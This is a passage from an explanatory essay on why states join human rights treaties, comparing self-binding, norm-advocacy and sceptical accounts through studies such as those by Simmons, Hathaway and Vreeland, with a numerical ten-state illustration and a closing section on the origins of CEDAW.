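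The longest-standing democracies made the strongest commitments, contrary to the self-binding view, which predicts that countries with an unstable record of democracy would do so during their democratic periods. Compared with non-democracies, the estimated effect was 1.39 for countries that had been democratic since about the First World War, and 0.38 for democracies with an unstable record. Simmons also measured how much a country's level of democracy had fluctuated and how much it had improved over five years, but neither measure gave a clear result. Among five other UN treaties, only the convention against torture offered some support for self-binding, with an effect of 0.66 for the unstable democracies and 0.55 for the oldest ones.

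The more consistent influence in Simmons's results was how far other governments in the same region had committed themselves. It clearly predicted commitment in three of her four models of the covenant and for all five of the other treaties. She interprets this as external socialisation, but she could not tell whether governments had come to believe in the norms or were protecting their reputations. Foreign aid and International Monetary Fund loans made no measurable difference, which counts against the idea that rich countries bought these commitments.

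She also found that countries with a British legal heritage made weaker commitments, and suggested that this might explain Britain's resistance in 1950. In common-law systems, judges develop much of the law through precedent, and a treaty can disrupt that process. But legal tradition does not explain the wider European pattern. Ireland, also a common-law country, wanted a compulsory court, while all the Scandinavian countries except Iceland opposed one.

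Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013), in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*, reached a result much closer to Moravcsik's. They argued that self-binding should matter only for institutions that really constrain their members, so they scored how demanding each institution was from 0 to 10. The score was based on features such as regular human rights reports, formal consultation with non-governmental organisations, and the power to expel a member for violations. The League of Arab States scored 2, the UN convention on discrimination against women scored 6, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe scored 8. The data covered 57 international organisations and 36 UN treaties from 1945 to 2000, with 6,157 yearly observations from 173 countries.

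States that had moved towards democracy in the previous five years were no more likely than others to join a human rights institution. But those that joined accepted roughly double the sovereignty cost that other states did. The cost rose by over 70 per cent for organisations and by about 30 per cent for treaties.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues added together the scores of all the institutions a state joined in a year, so a high total could reflect many memberships rather than demanding ones. The total was closely correlated with the number of organisations joined, at 0.93 where 1 is a perfect match. They report nearly identical results using the average or highest score instead. The index also measures how an institution is designed, which may differ from what it does to a government that breaks the rules.

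### Why the results differ

The choice of institutions explains part of the difference. Simmons studied only UN treaties, for which Hafner-Burton and colleagues also found a weaker effect. A UN committee that reads reports and issues recommendations gives little protection to a government worried about its successor. In the illustration, a government facing a 30 per cent chance of an undemocratic successor would gain 0.3 from joining if such a committee prevented 1 per cent of the loss. It would gain 6 from a court that prevented 20 per cent of the loss.

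The two studies also measured different things. Simmons scored a country's total commitment in every year, including years long after it had joined. Hafner-Burton and colleagues recorded how demanding a body was only in the year a country joined it, and counted a country as democratising only if it had changed within the past five years. A country might join several demanding bodies soon after a dictatorship ends and then do little more for decades. Their method would pick up that burst of joining, but Simmons's could miss it because she also counted the later years.

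Simmons's regional measure could also hide some self-binding. When dictatorships fall across a region at about the same time, as in Eastern Europe after 1989, each new democracy may join to protect itself. The regional average then rises, and the pattern looks like neighbours influencing one another. Her data cannot rule this out, though self-binding of this kind would not explain why long-established democracies made such strong commitments.

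Even if democratising states do choose institutions that constrain them more, fear of their successors may not be the reason. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggest two others. A new government may want to show its citizens and foreign investors that its reforms are genuine, or established democracies may offer it something in return. The European Union, for instance, all but required applicants to join various human rights treaties and organisations before admitting them. The finding held when the researchers removed existing EU members from the sample, but the sample still included Eastern European countries hoping to join. It also held after controlling for foreign aid and a communist past, so outside inducement is less likely to be the whole explanation. The data still cannot show how much of the effect comes from self-binding.

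### Which states self-binding leaves out

Self-binding can protect any policy that a government wants to outlast it, whether free trade or a limit on using AI to concentrate power. Moravcsik cites the North American Free Trade Agreement, in which Mexico won relatively few economic concessions but made its market reforms harder to reverse. Autocrats can use the same method, as the conservative monarchies of the Holy Alliance did in the nineteenth century when they cooperated to hold back liberalism and nationalism at home and abroad.

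But this explanation applies only under narrow conditions. The government must care about the policy. One that does not care whether daughters inherit, for example, has no reform to protect, however insecure its hold on power. The government must also fear that its successors will reverse the policy, yet have enough control to commit the country before they take office. It needs other governments that support the policy and an outside body whose judgments will matter to people at home.

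Such a regime therefore tends to leave out the states that behave worst, except those that join without intending to comply. Spain and Portugal were dictatorships in 1950 and took little interest in the European negotiations, and the Council of Europe did not invite them. According to Hansard, Portugal accepted individual petition in 1978 and Spain in 1983, after their dictatorships had ended.

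## The view that shared moral concern can build a regime

A government that sees nothing wrong with letting sons inherit ahead of daughters has no self-binding motive to join a treaty, so the pressure to change has to come from people who object, at home or abroad. Donnelly compared eight global and regional human rights regimes and attributed much of their growth to the moral concern of people abroad.

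Besides moral concern, his list of causes includes changes in the distribution of power between states, and he expected the same causes to bring only limited growth after 1986. That forecast now looks too cautious. In 1989 the UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which nearly every state has since ratified, and the 1994 reform strengthened the European court. But the Cold War ended in the same years, so this later growth may owe as much to the shift in power as to moral concern.

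### What concern abroad is worth

The ten-state illustration can show how much concern a regime would need. Suppose the reform is now purely domestic, with no smoke drifting across borders. Each state still loses 5 by reforming and gains 2 at home, for a net loss of 3. Four states care about people elsewhere and value each foreign state's compliance at 0.5, while the other six are indifferent.

If all ten comply, each concerned state loses 3 at home but gains 4.5 from the other nine, for a net gain of 1.5. The four concerned states together gain 6, and the six indifferent states together lose 18. If the concerned states value each foreign reform at 1 instead of 0.5, each has a net gain of 6.

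| Value placed on each foreign reform | Gain to the four concerned states | Loss to the six indifferent states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 18 | −12 |
| 1 | 24 | 18 | +6 |

With a value of 0.5, the concerned states cannot compensate the others and still gain. With a value of 1, they could pay each indifferent state 3.5 to comply, or 21 in all, and keep 3 for themselves. Governments have occasionally made such payments, as when Britain paid Spain in 1817 to restrict its slave trade. Concern can also spread to more states instead of growing stronger. At a value of 0.5, the total becomes positive once seven of the ten states care.

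Compensation has the same problem as payments for forests, because one foreign reform is worth only 1 to a concerned state but costs 3.5 to buy. Governments might also learn to threaten an abuse to collect money for stopping it.

The example is artificial in one respect, because states that campaign against a practice abroad have usually ended it at home first. They then have no reform of their own to offer in exchange for another state's, so they have to rely on money, pressure or persuasion.

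Persuasion can work without a bargain between governments. If a campaign raises a government's gain at home from 2 to 5.5, the government comes out 0.5 ahead and will reform without payment or a treaty. The government only has to give more weight to the benefit for women, perhaps because women have organised and begun to vote, or because officials have come to think the old law unjust. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, call this "strategic social construction". Campaigners plan as carefully as any other political actor, but they are trying to change what other people want.

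### How accepted practices became crimes

Governments once took part in several activities that are now banned worldwide. Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, examined norms against piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals. He gives two main reasons why states built regimes around such norms. States acting alone or in pairs could not police crimes that crossed borders, and people objected to the activities for moral and emotional reasons unrelated to political or economic advantage. Those reasons included compassion and religious belief, but also fear, prejudice and paternalism.

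He describes these bans as developing in four or five stages, which the reading notes *Nadelman* (2008) quote at length. At first, most societies consider the activity legitimate under certain conditions, and states are often its main practitioners. Legal scholars, religious groups and other campaigners then redefine it as an evil, and open government involvement gradually loses legitimacy. Next, campaigners press every state to make the activity a crime and to join international conventions against it. If they succeed, police act against it in much of the world, and international institutions coordinate the policing. In some cases, the activity eventually persists only on a small scale in obscure places.

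Whether a ban succeeds depends mainly on how well authorities can police the activity. A navy can find and capture a pirate ship, but heroin is easy to hide, and neither the seller nor the buyer has any reason to report the sale. A ban can therefore fail even with nearly universal support on paper. New technology may make an activity easier or harder to police.

According to *Nadelman*, norms that became global prohibitions typically resembled the criminal laws of the states that had dominated world politics, and they dealt with activities that crossed borders in some way. Both features make these bans weaker evidence that moral concern alone can build a regime, since powerful states could press their own laws on others and police forces had practical reasons to cooperate.

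An activity can cross borders without materially harming the people who want to stop it. A slave ship sailing from West Africa to Brazil did no material harm to the British campaigners who opposed the slave trade. But the British navy could intervene while the ship was at sea, whereas foreign governments have no such opportunity with an inheritance law.

Moral agreement may also make a treaty unnecessary. People almost everywhere condemn cannibalism and human sacrifice, but governments have little need for an international regime to ban them. Like the state that gains 5.5 from reform, each government has enough reason to act alone. Moral concern is most likely to produce a treaty when it is strong in some countries and weak in others.

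### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. They look for norms in the reasons governments give for their actions, because a government need not justify a practice that nobody thinks wrong. Researchers can then identify a norm without inferring it from the conduct they want to explain. Keohane had criticised behavioural definitions of regimes for making that inference. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a successful norm goes through three stages: emergence, a "norm cascade" in which many states adopt it quickly, and internalisation.

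**Emergence** begins with norm entrepreneurs, the people or groups who start a campaign to have a practice seen as wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues wanted armies to treat the wounded and medical staff as neutrals. Commanders were used to treating captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war, so the campaigners had to persuade them that they could protect medical workers and still win.

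A new norm always competes with an existing one. Campaigners for women's suffrage faced settled ideas about women's proper role. Some deliberately behaved improperly to challenge those ideas, chaining themselves to fences, breaking the windows of government buildings and going on hunger strike. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain such sacrifices without empathy, altruism or belief in an ideal. They add that campaigners may be acting on a new understanding of their own interests, as suffragists were when they tried to convince other women that they needed the vote.

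Norm entrepreneurs rarely succeed without an organisation from which to campaign, however strong their conviction. Some create one for the purpose, while others work through a body such as the UN or the World Bank, whose own priorities then affect which norms it promotes. Either way, they usually need governments to take up the cause. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm seldom reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. Some states are critical, either because the norm cannot achieve its aim without them or because they have moral standing.

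**The cascade** follows this tipping point. Governments begin to adopt the norm even without strong pressure from their own citizens. Other governments praise those that conform and criticise those that do not, sometimes adding sanctions or rewards. Campaign groups and international organisations press the remaining states to change their laws and ratify treaties. A government may give way because it wants to belong, because its leaders want to think well of themselves, or because foreign approval helps it stay in power. Citizens compare their government with others, so criticism from abroad can weaken its authority at home.

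**Internalisation** is complete when people take the norm for granted and no longer debate it. Habit can help, and so can professional training, as when medical schools teach doctors to put patients' lives first.

Women's suffrage is one of their main examples. They date its emergence from the Seneca Falls Conference, a women's rights meeting in the United States in 1848. An international campaign began only in 1904, when women's rights advocates founded the International Women's Suffrage Association. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to give women the vote. The United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later, so the most powerful states did not start the trend.

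Finnemore and Sikkink take their figures for the spread of women's suffrage from a quantitative study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan. By 1930, twenty states had adopted it, about a third of those that existed then. About forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but some did afterwards.

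The difference before and after 1930 is good evidence that foreign influence became more important, but it does not show what kind of influence it was. Japan gave women the vote in 1945 under American occupation, which had little to do with a desire for esteem. India and Israel adopted equal suffrage as newly independent states, with no earlier electoral system of their own to reform. Finnemore and Sikkink also acknowledge that researchers have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when one will.

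Suffrage also spread before there was a global treaty on it. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention on women's political rights only in 1952. The first intergovernmental agency for women's issues, the Inter-American Commission of Women, dates from 1928, but the norm advanced in much the same way in regions without such a body. Suffrage therefore supports the claim that a norm about purely domestic practice can spread between countries, but it is much weaker evidence that norm advocacy creates regimes, at least if a regime means a treaty.

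Finnemore and Sikkink think most norms need international rules or organisations before they can cascade. Written rules make clear what counts as a violation and give governments a procedure for coordinating their disapproval.

The ten-state illustration suggests one way a norm could spread once enough states adopt it. Suppose a few states have already reformed because of campaigns at home, and each remaining state loses 1 in standing for every state that has reformed. A remaining state would still lose 3 by reforming. If two states have reformed, it loses only 2 by staying out, so it doesn't reform. If four have reformed, it would lose 4 by staying out, so it reforms too, which adds to the pressure on the rest. The result depends heavily on how much governments mind disapproval. If each remaining state lost only 0.5 in standing for every reformer, seven states would have to reform before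 the rest followed. A government might also avoid the disapproval with a smaller loss by signing a treaty without changing its law.

If governments adopt norms to gain approval, those least sure of their standing should be the most eager to adopt them. This makes the European negotiations of 1949–50 harder to interpret, because the new democracies that wanted a binding court may have been seeking approval as well as protection against later governments. Moravcsik documented that the older democracies resisted, which is harder to reconcile with the moral explanation.

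### Seeking pressure from abroad

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described how campaigners who have no way to influence their own government can get help from outside the country, a process they called the boomerang. Bassano's *The Boomerang Pattern* (2014) credits them with the first clear model of international human rights activism, in which groups mainly in poorer countries work with international organisations to deal with abuses by their own governments.

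A women's group that wants inheritance law changed but cannot get a hearing in parliament might send its evidence to an organisation abroad. That organisation publicises the evidence and lobbies its own government or an international body, which then puts pressure on the group's government. The group's demand now has more power behind it, because its first-hand testimony is combined with the foreign partner's access to newspapers and ministers. The process requires moral interdependence, since the people abroad have no material reason to help.

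Norm advocacy also requires a government that outsiders can influence. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, reviews seven books on advocacy campaigns, including Susan Burgerman's work on El Salvador and Guatemala. Burgerman concluded that human rights groups could succeed there only if they had an international norm to appeal to, organised allies inside the country, and national leaders who controlled the armed forces and cared about their reputation abroad. Even then, a major power with overriding security or economic interests in the country could prevent success. Price asks why some leaders care about their reputation, because without an answer researchers cannot predict which governments will give way.

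Keck and Sikkink also argued that some issues attract support across cultures more easily than others. They thought campaigns were especially effective when the issue was either bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, with a short causal chain between the act and the harm, or legal equality of opportunity. A policeman who beats a prisoner is clearly responsible for the injury. When a government cuts spending on clinics to repay its debts and children later die of untreated diseases, more people may suffer, but it is harder to say who is to blame. The inequality in a law that favours sons is clear to anyone who reads it, even though the law does no direct bodily harm.

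Campaigners can influence which features of an issue people notice. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how opponents of female genital mutilation won little support while they called it female circumcision, because many societies value circumcision for boys. They won more support when they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women, which also connected it to human rights norms that governments had already accepted.

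Price calls connecting a new norm to an established one "grafting" and considers it one of the most important findings in the books he reviews. For example, international norms against extrajudicial killings developed quickly once the issue was on the agenda, because established human rights standards already covered the principle. Amnesty International had a harder task with secret abductions by governments, which had no name until it began to treat "disappearances" as a separate category of abuse.

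Most causes can be described in several ways, so a researcher who already knows which campaign won can easily find Keck and Sikkink's favourable features in it. Their list might explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance movement, run by many of the same people, did not achieve a worldwide norm against alcohol. But temperance campaigners often described drunken men beating their wives and children, which also fits the list because it is bodily harm to innocent people and has a fairly short causal chain.

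Earlier work by Price on chemical weapons, which Finnemore and Sikkink cite, gives another reason for doubt. Price argued that these weapons were no more terrible than others and that their intrinsic qualities could not explain why states had singled them out. He thought it more important that people associated them with poison, which states had already prohibited.

### Campaigns that fail and causes that nobody adopts

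Most research on norm advocacy starts with a campaign that achieved something and traces how, so it has the same weakness as research that includes only successful treaties. Finnemore and Sikkink say that many new norms never reach a tipping point, but temperance is almost the only failure they discuss.

Price sees some merit in this criticism, and the books he reviews illustrate the problem. Ann Marie Clark attributes Amnesty's success to its preference for principle over compromise. A case study of Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, credits the opposite strategy of building coalitions with insiders and appealing to their self-interest. Each explanation may be right for its own organisation, but to know whether either strategy generally works, researchers would also have to look for campaigns that used it and failed.

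The same problem affects the argument that weak treaties are worth having because they grow stronger. Amnesty used principles from the Universal Declaration in later campaigns for more specific rules, and states added stricter commitments to some environmental treaties that had begun with general ones. But Price points out that a proper test would also include weak agreements that led to nothing. Without them, nobody can say how often a weak treaty becomes a strong one and how often governments merely learn from it that they can ignore international law.

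The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied causes that leading advocacy groups had not taken up. In *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2007), she asked why the stigma against children born of wartime rape had received so little attention. The cause might seem well suited to a campaign, because these children are vulnerable and have done nothing wrong. It also had advocates. *Governing the global agenda* (Carpenter 2012) describes a meeting in Cologne in December 2006 at which human rights activists from several countries discussed the problems of children fathered by foreign soldiers, including those born of rape.

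Carpenter held focus groups with humanitarian workers and analysed how they talked about the issue. She concluded that relations between advocacy networks mattered more than what happened within any one of them. For instance, a cause can be neglected if children's organisations and groups that help rape survivors each see it as the other's responsibility.

In *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014) used a later set of focus groups to study more broadly how the organisations at the centre of advocacy networks choose their issues. Practitioners mentioned five kinds of influence: the person promoting the issue, the organisation that might adopt it, the political context, the issue itself, and relations within the network. When they judged particular causes, they referred much more consistently to the issue itself and to relations within the network. This partly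 supports Keck and Sikkink, since the features of an issue do seem to matter, but it also suggests that a promising issue can fail for reasons unrelated to its merits.

Focus group participants may give more respectable reasons for neglecting a cause than their real ones. Even so, the findings complicate Donnelly's explanation. People cannot object to a foreign practice they have never heard of, and advocacy organisations influence which practices they hear about. The absence of a treaty therefore does not prove that people abroad would be indifferent if they knew about a practice.

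Carpenter developed the argument in her book *"Lost" Causes*. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of it, she regards the support of "gatekeepers" such as the UN, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty as instrumental in whether a new issue becomes a global norm. New ideas can enter these organisations because staff move between them and may promote issues that suit their expertise or ambitions. But without a gatekeeper's support, a norm entrepreneur with a good case may wait a long time for an issue to become a norm.

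The campaign against fully autonomous weapons, which could select and attack targets without a human decision, shows how quickly a neglected issue can gain support. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* reports that a small activist group called the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had raised the issue since 2004, but other advocacy groups virtually ignored its calls for a ban. Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012, and by April 2013 a group of nongovernmental organisations had launched a campaign outside the British Parliament. The timing fits Carpenter's argument, but armed drones had also become much more familiar in those years, which may have made the danger easier to believe and persuaded Human Rights Watch to act.

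## The view that such treaties are cheap promises

Sceptics think campaigns for human rights treaties usually win a government's signature but don't change its conduct. They argue first that the other members have little reason to bear the cost of sanctions, since a breach does them no material harm. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, points out that monitoring is usually weak as well. Most treaties rely on governments to report on themselves, and a government that fails to report faces no real penalty.

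The ten-state illustration shows how this can make a treaty worse than no treaty. Once four states have reformed, each of the others would rather reform, at a loss of 3, than lose 4 in standing. A treaty might let such a government sign, at a loss of 0.5, and escape the disapproval unless outsiders discover that it has changed nothing. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the average loss from an empty signature is 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9. Signing without reforming remains the smaller loss until the chance of discovery passes 62.5 per cent. Below that level, the treaty lets the government avoid a reform it would otherwise have made.

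### Signing for reputation

Hathaway explains ratification through "position taking", an idea from research on the US Congress. A member of Congress can please voters by supporting a bill even if it never has any effect, and a government can please foreign observers in the same way by ratifying a treaty. Some of these observers are campaigners who care about the outcome but cannot easily check it, and others are investors who want something to show their shareholders. The people at risk of torture are mostly not among them, so the government can take the credit without protecting those people.

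To find out whether treaties change conduct, she assembled data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of men in parliament. She first compared how often countries with different records had ratified, and found that the worst offenders sometimes ratified as often as the countries with the best records.

The table gives her figures for torture in countries that scored at least 6 on a ten-point democracy scale. It compares membership of the UN Convention against Torture with acceptance of its Article 21, an optional clause that lets other member states file complaints.

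| Level of torture | Had ratified the convention | Had accepted Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (highest) | 51% | 2% |

Some of the best evidence for the sceptics is that governments that torture more are about as likely as others to ratify the treaty, but much less likely to accept complaints. They seem willing to promise not to torture as long as nobody can formally accuse them of breaking that promise, even though governments almost never bring such complaints.

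These comparisons cannot show a treaty's effect, because the same conditions may lead a country both to ratify and to behave well. Hathaway therefore estimated how a country's record varied with the years since it had ratified. She controlled for its record the year before, its wealth, population and level of democracy, and any wars. No treaty was reliably associated with better conduct, and most of the UN treaties had no clear relationship with conduct. Members of the Genocide Convention and the torture convention had worse records than expected, but each result held in only one of two versions of the analysis.

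Full democracies did somewhat better. Those that had ratified the 1952 convention on women's political rights had more women in parliament than expected, but those that had joined the torture convention had worse torture records than expected.

Hathaway does not claim to have proved that treaties make governments behave worse. Governments with bad records may be more inclined to ratify, and she could not rule that out statistically. Observers may also learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified, but she thought this explanation unlikely because the US State Department's reports seemed less critical of a country just after it ratified.

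Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar result with data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They used annual reports by the State Department and Amnesty International to score each state from 1 to 5 on murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They also counted how many of six core UN treaties it had ratified. States with more ratifications were more repressive than their past conduct, wealth, population, trade and level of democracy would predict. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. But the link was no longer statistically clear when the analysis allowed for general differences between years.

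### Whether reporting became stricter

That weaker result would be expected if the people who report on abuse had become stricter over time. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* (2014), the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that monitors had come to look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more kinds of act as abuse. A country's score could therefore get worse while its conduct improved.

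Suppose a country's police torture 100 people in 1980 and monitors hear of 20 of them. By 2000 the police torture 60 people, but monitors hear of 30. Reported torture has risen by half while actual torture has fallen by 40 per cent. If the country ratified the convention in between, torture will appear to have increased after it joined. Many countries ratified treaties over these decades, so stricter reporting could make treaties in general look harmful.

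To correct for this, Fariss combined the annual scores with records of mass killings and other extreme events, which researchers compile afterwards and revise. He assumed that the standard for those records had stayed the same, but allowed the standard for the annual scores to change from year to year. If mass killings became rarer while the annual scores stayed flat, his model would treat this as evidence that the scoring had become stricter. On the corrected measure, respect for human rights had improved, and countries that had ratified the torture convention behaved better than those that had not.

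Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had checked for a different reporting problem, that ratification itself might attract more scrutiny. They took a random sample of 15 countries and, for those that had joined the torture convention, compared State Department reports from three years before ratification, the year of ratification and three years after. The reports did not consistently give more space to torture afterwards. This suggests that ratification did not attract more scrutiny, but it cannot rule out a gradual tightening of reporting standards for every country. Hathaway's results are less vulnerable to such tightening because she included a time trend, which should absorb much of any steady change in standards.

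In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged Fariss's correction, arguing that his result depended heavily on the records of mass killing. They replaced the scores for lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and still got the same upward trend. When they relaxed his assumptions, the improvement disappeared. Mass killing may well have become rarer without any fall in ordinary police torture. Even on Fariss's measure, governments that were already improving may have been more willing to ratify. His work makes it much harder to claim that treaties increase repression, but does not establish that they reduce it.

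### Why dictators join the torture convention

Dictatorships that torture more are more likely to join the convention against torture. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, examined this pattern for the years 1985 to 1996. On one of his two measures, dictatorships with frequent torture ratified at a rate of 5.8 per cent a year, those with occasional torture ratified at 3.4 per cent, and those without torture never ratified.

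Vreeland attributes this to pressure from domestic opponents. Where a ruler allows only one party or none, people are nearly certain that dissent will be punished, so few dissent and the police have less occasion to torture. If the ruler legalises other parties, the limits of dissent become less clear, more people overstep them, and the police torture more. The new parties also have some power to demand concessions, and joining the convention is an easy one to grant. A ruler who governs by fear alone faces no such demand, and wouldn't want to weaken that fear with even a symbolic gesture.

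On Hathaway's five-point scale, torture averaged 3.1 in dictatorships with several legal parties and 2.8 in the rest. The gap is small, but it remained after Vreeland controlled for civil war, population and other factors. He also found support for the prediction that multiparty dictatorships were more likely to join the convention. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet's government legalised parties and signed the convention in 1987, then ratified it in 1988.

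The concession was usually limited. Of the 122 dictatorships Vreeland observed between 1984 and 1996, 38 ratified the convention, but only five accepted the clauses that let other states and individuals bring complaints.

Vreeland acknowledges that Western pressure could also explain the pattern, by leading a ruler both to legalise parties and to sign treaties. Closed dictatorships might also be better at hiding torture. He doubts this, because the researchers who compiled the data rarely had to revise a score when past torture came to light.

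In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) see a ruler's signature as a threat to the opposition rather than a concession to it. They assume that a ruler who signs and then tortures will face some additional penalty, such as prosecution by a later government. Signing therefore makes losing power more dangerous for him, which shows his opponents how hard he will fight to keep it.

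Suppose a ruler would lose 8 by giving up power and 10 by fighting an uprising, so he would step down if faced with an uprising. If the convention adds a likely punishment worth 4 to the loss from giving up power, that loss rises to 12 and he will fight. Opponents who understand this are less likely to rise against him.

Hollyer and Rosendorff found that authoritarian governments that tortured more heavily in one year were more likely to sign the convention in the next. Opposition activity then fell in the countries that had signed and rose in those that had not, and the signing regimes survived longer than the others.

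These findings do not clearly show whether signing a treaty works as a threat or as a concession. Opponents may go quiet because a ruler has frightened them or because he has given them something they wanted, and both explanations predict that heavy torturers will sign. Rulers who already feel secure may also be more willing to risk signing.

If Hollyer and Rosendorff are right, the promise is insincere but can still harm the ruler, since a treaty that could not harm him would not make his threat more believable. Pinochet's later history shows that this risk is real. Chile had never accepted the complaint clauses, but a decade after it joined, British and Spanish courts used the convention's extradition provisions against him.

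### Rewards from abroad

Powerful states might also reward governments for ratifying, with aid, trade or diplomatic approval. There is little evidence for this, and Simmons's results on aid and loans count against it. According to the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2010), Simmons and others also object that Western governments would have little reason to reward such obviously insincere promises.

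Richard Nielsen and Beth Simmons later tested the idea more directly in *Rewards for Ratification* (2015). They looked at whether governments that ratified human rights treaties then received more aid, more economic agreements or more public praise, and found almost no evidence that they did. This is a serious problem for any account in which states ratify to get something in return. Some governments may still have ratified in the mistaken hope of a reward, and in a few cases the reward was real, as it was for applicants to the European Union.

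Nielsen and Simmons's result weakens Hathaway's account less, because she argues that ratification can relieve pressure for reform. A government benefits from avoiding criticism, but researchers cannot easily count the criticism it would otherwise have received.

### Shallow obligations and empty institutions

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with some treaties so well because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states usually keep their agreements without any threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement mattered little. If the ten states signed a treaty that required them only to keep the filters they already had, they would comply perfectly without making the air any cleaner.

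They called an agreement deep if it required states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. They argued that deep agreements need stronger enforcement because members usually have more to gain by cheating. On this view, a good record of compliance without enforcement may be a sign that the obligations are shallow.

Vreeland takes their argument to imply that governments join only the treaties they already obey. This fits democracies reasonably well, since democracies that do not torture join the torture convention at the highest rates, but it does not fit dictatorships. Simmons also found that a country's earlier record on civil and political rights did not predict how far it committed itself to any of the six core UN treaties.

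The torture convention requires governments to make torture a crime, train their police and compensate victims, so it is not a shallow treaty for a government that tortures. Its weakness is that a government can ignore these duties with few consequences. Shallow treaties and unenforced ones both leave conduct unchanged, but compliance will be good with shallow treaties and poor with unenforced ones. To judge either kind of treaty, a researcher has to estimate what its members would have done without it.

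States can also set up a body that requires nothing of them. In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020), Radoslav Dimitrov uses the term "empty institutions" for bodies, including the UN forest forum, that governments deliberately designed without the capacity to make or carry out policy. He argues that they hide the failure of negotiations from the public and reduce the pressure on governments to do more.

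If he is right, campaigners might sometimes do better with an open failure than with a weak institution. That is hard to test, because nobody knows whether an open failure would have led to a stronger agreement later. Weak bodies can also gain powers that their founders withheld. The UN Commission on Human Rights at first had no power to act on complaints, but in 1970 the UN gave it a procedure for examining complaints that revealed a consistent pattern of gross violations.

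### When a promise becomes costly

The risk a government takes by ratifying a treaty depends on what can happen inside the country afterwards. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* treats a country's own legal system as the main enforcer of its treaty obligations. A government that ratifies may lose cases at home if its judges are independent and willing to apply the treaty, while a dictator who controls the judges risks much less. This may explain Hathaway's finding that democracies that torture are less likely to join human rights treaties, which Vreeland contrasts with the pattern among dictatorships.

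It also fits where other researchers have found improvement. *Justice Lost*, an article on the most repressive states, notes that Simmons found some hope for reform in democratising countries and Eric Neumayer in established democracies. In dictatorships, however, Neumayer found that the torture convention appeared to go with more violations. The studies he used predate Fariss's correction, so the apparent harm is less certain than the contrast between the two kinds of government.

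Campaigners may be able to make it harder for governments to break promises they never meant to keep. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that as more states ratified, even insincerely, human rights gained a legitimacy that activists could use against governments. In their data, states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations were less repressive. But they estimated the effect of these memberships separately from that of the treaties, and expected the memberships to reduce repression even in states that had not ratified. Their results therefore support the claim that such organisations help, but do not show that the organisations' influence comes from the treaties.

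The sceptics have good reason to reject ratification as evidence of good faith. Many governments that torture have joined the convention against torture but refused its complaint procedures, which sincere belief cannot easily explain. The sceptics explain less well why the treaties exist. A government can win credit or placate its opponents by signing only if somebody already cares about the practice, so their view assumes much of the same moral concern that norm advocates try to create. A study of who joined also cannot explain why the drafters included complaint procedures, which a treaty made only for show would not have needed.

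## What produced the women's rights treaty, and what it changed

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women (CEDAW) in December 1979 without a procedure for individual complaints. Its members promised to change their laws on marriage, work and nationality, and even their customs, but nobody abroad could make them do so. CEDAW now has 189 members, and several studies have found that women's rights improved after governments joined. The sceptics would predict wide membership for a treaty with no outside enforcement, but little change. Researchers have seldom found similar improvements for other UN human rights treaties.

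### Half a century of lobbying

The idea of a women's rights treaty came from campaigners who were making little progress at home. In the 1920s, Alice Paul's National Woman's Party failed to get an equal rights amendment into the US Constitution, and British feminists had also reached an impasse. Both groups turned to international law (Englehart and Miller 2020, *Women's Rights in International Law*). Paul's party hoped that if other countries adopted an equal rights treaty, Congress would feel pressure to follow. This was an early version of the boomerang, except that the campaigners lived in two of the world's most powerful countries.

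The women campaigning for the treaty failed for twenty years, partly because other women opposed them. Moderates in the American League of Women Voters thought the demand too radical, and their allies feared that strict legal equality would abolish the special protections that working women had won. These opponents helped block the treaty at the League of Nations, which instead set up a commission to study women's legal status.

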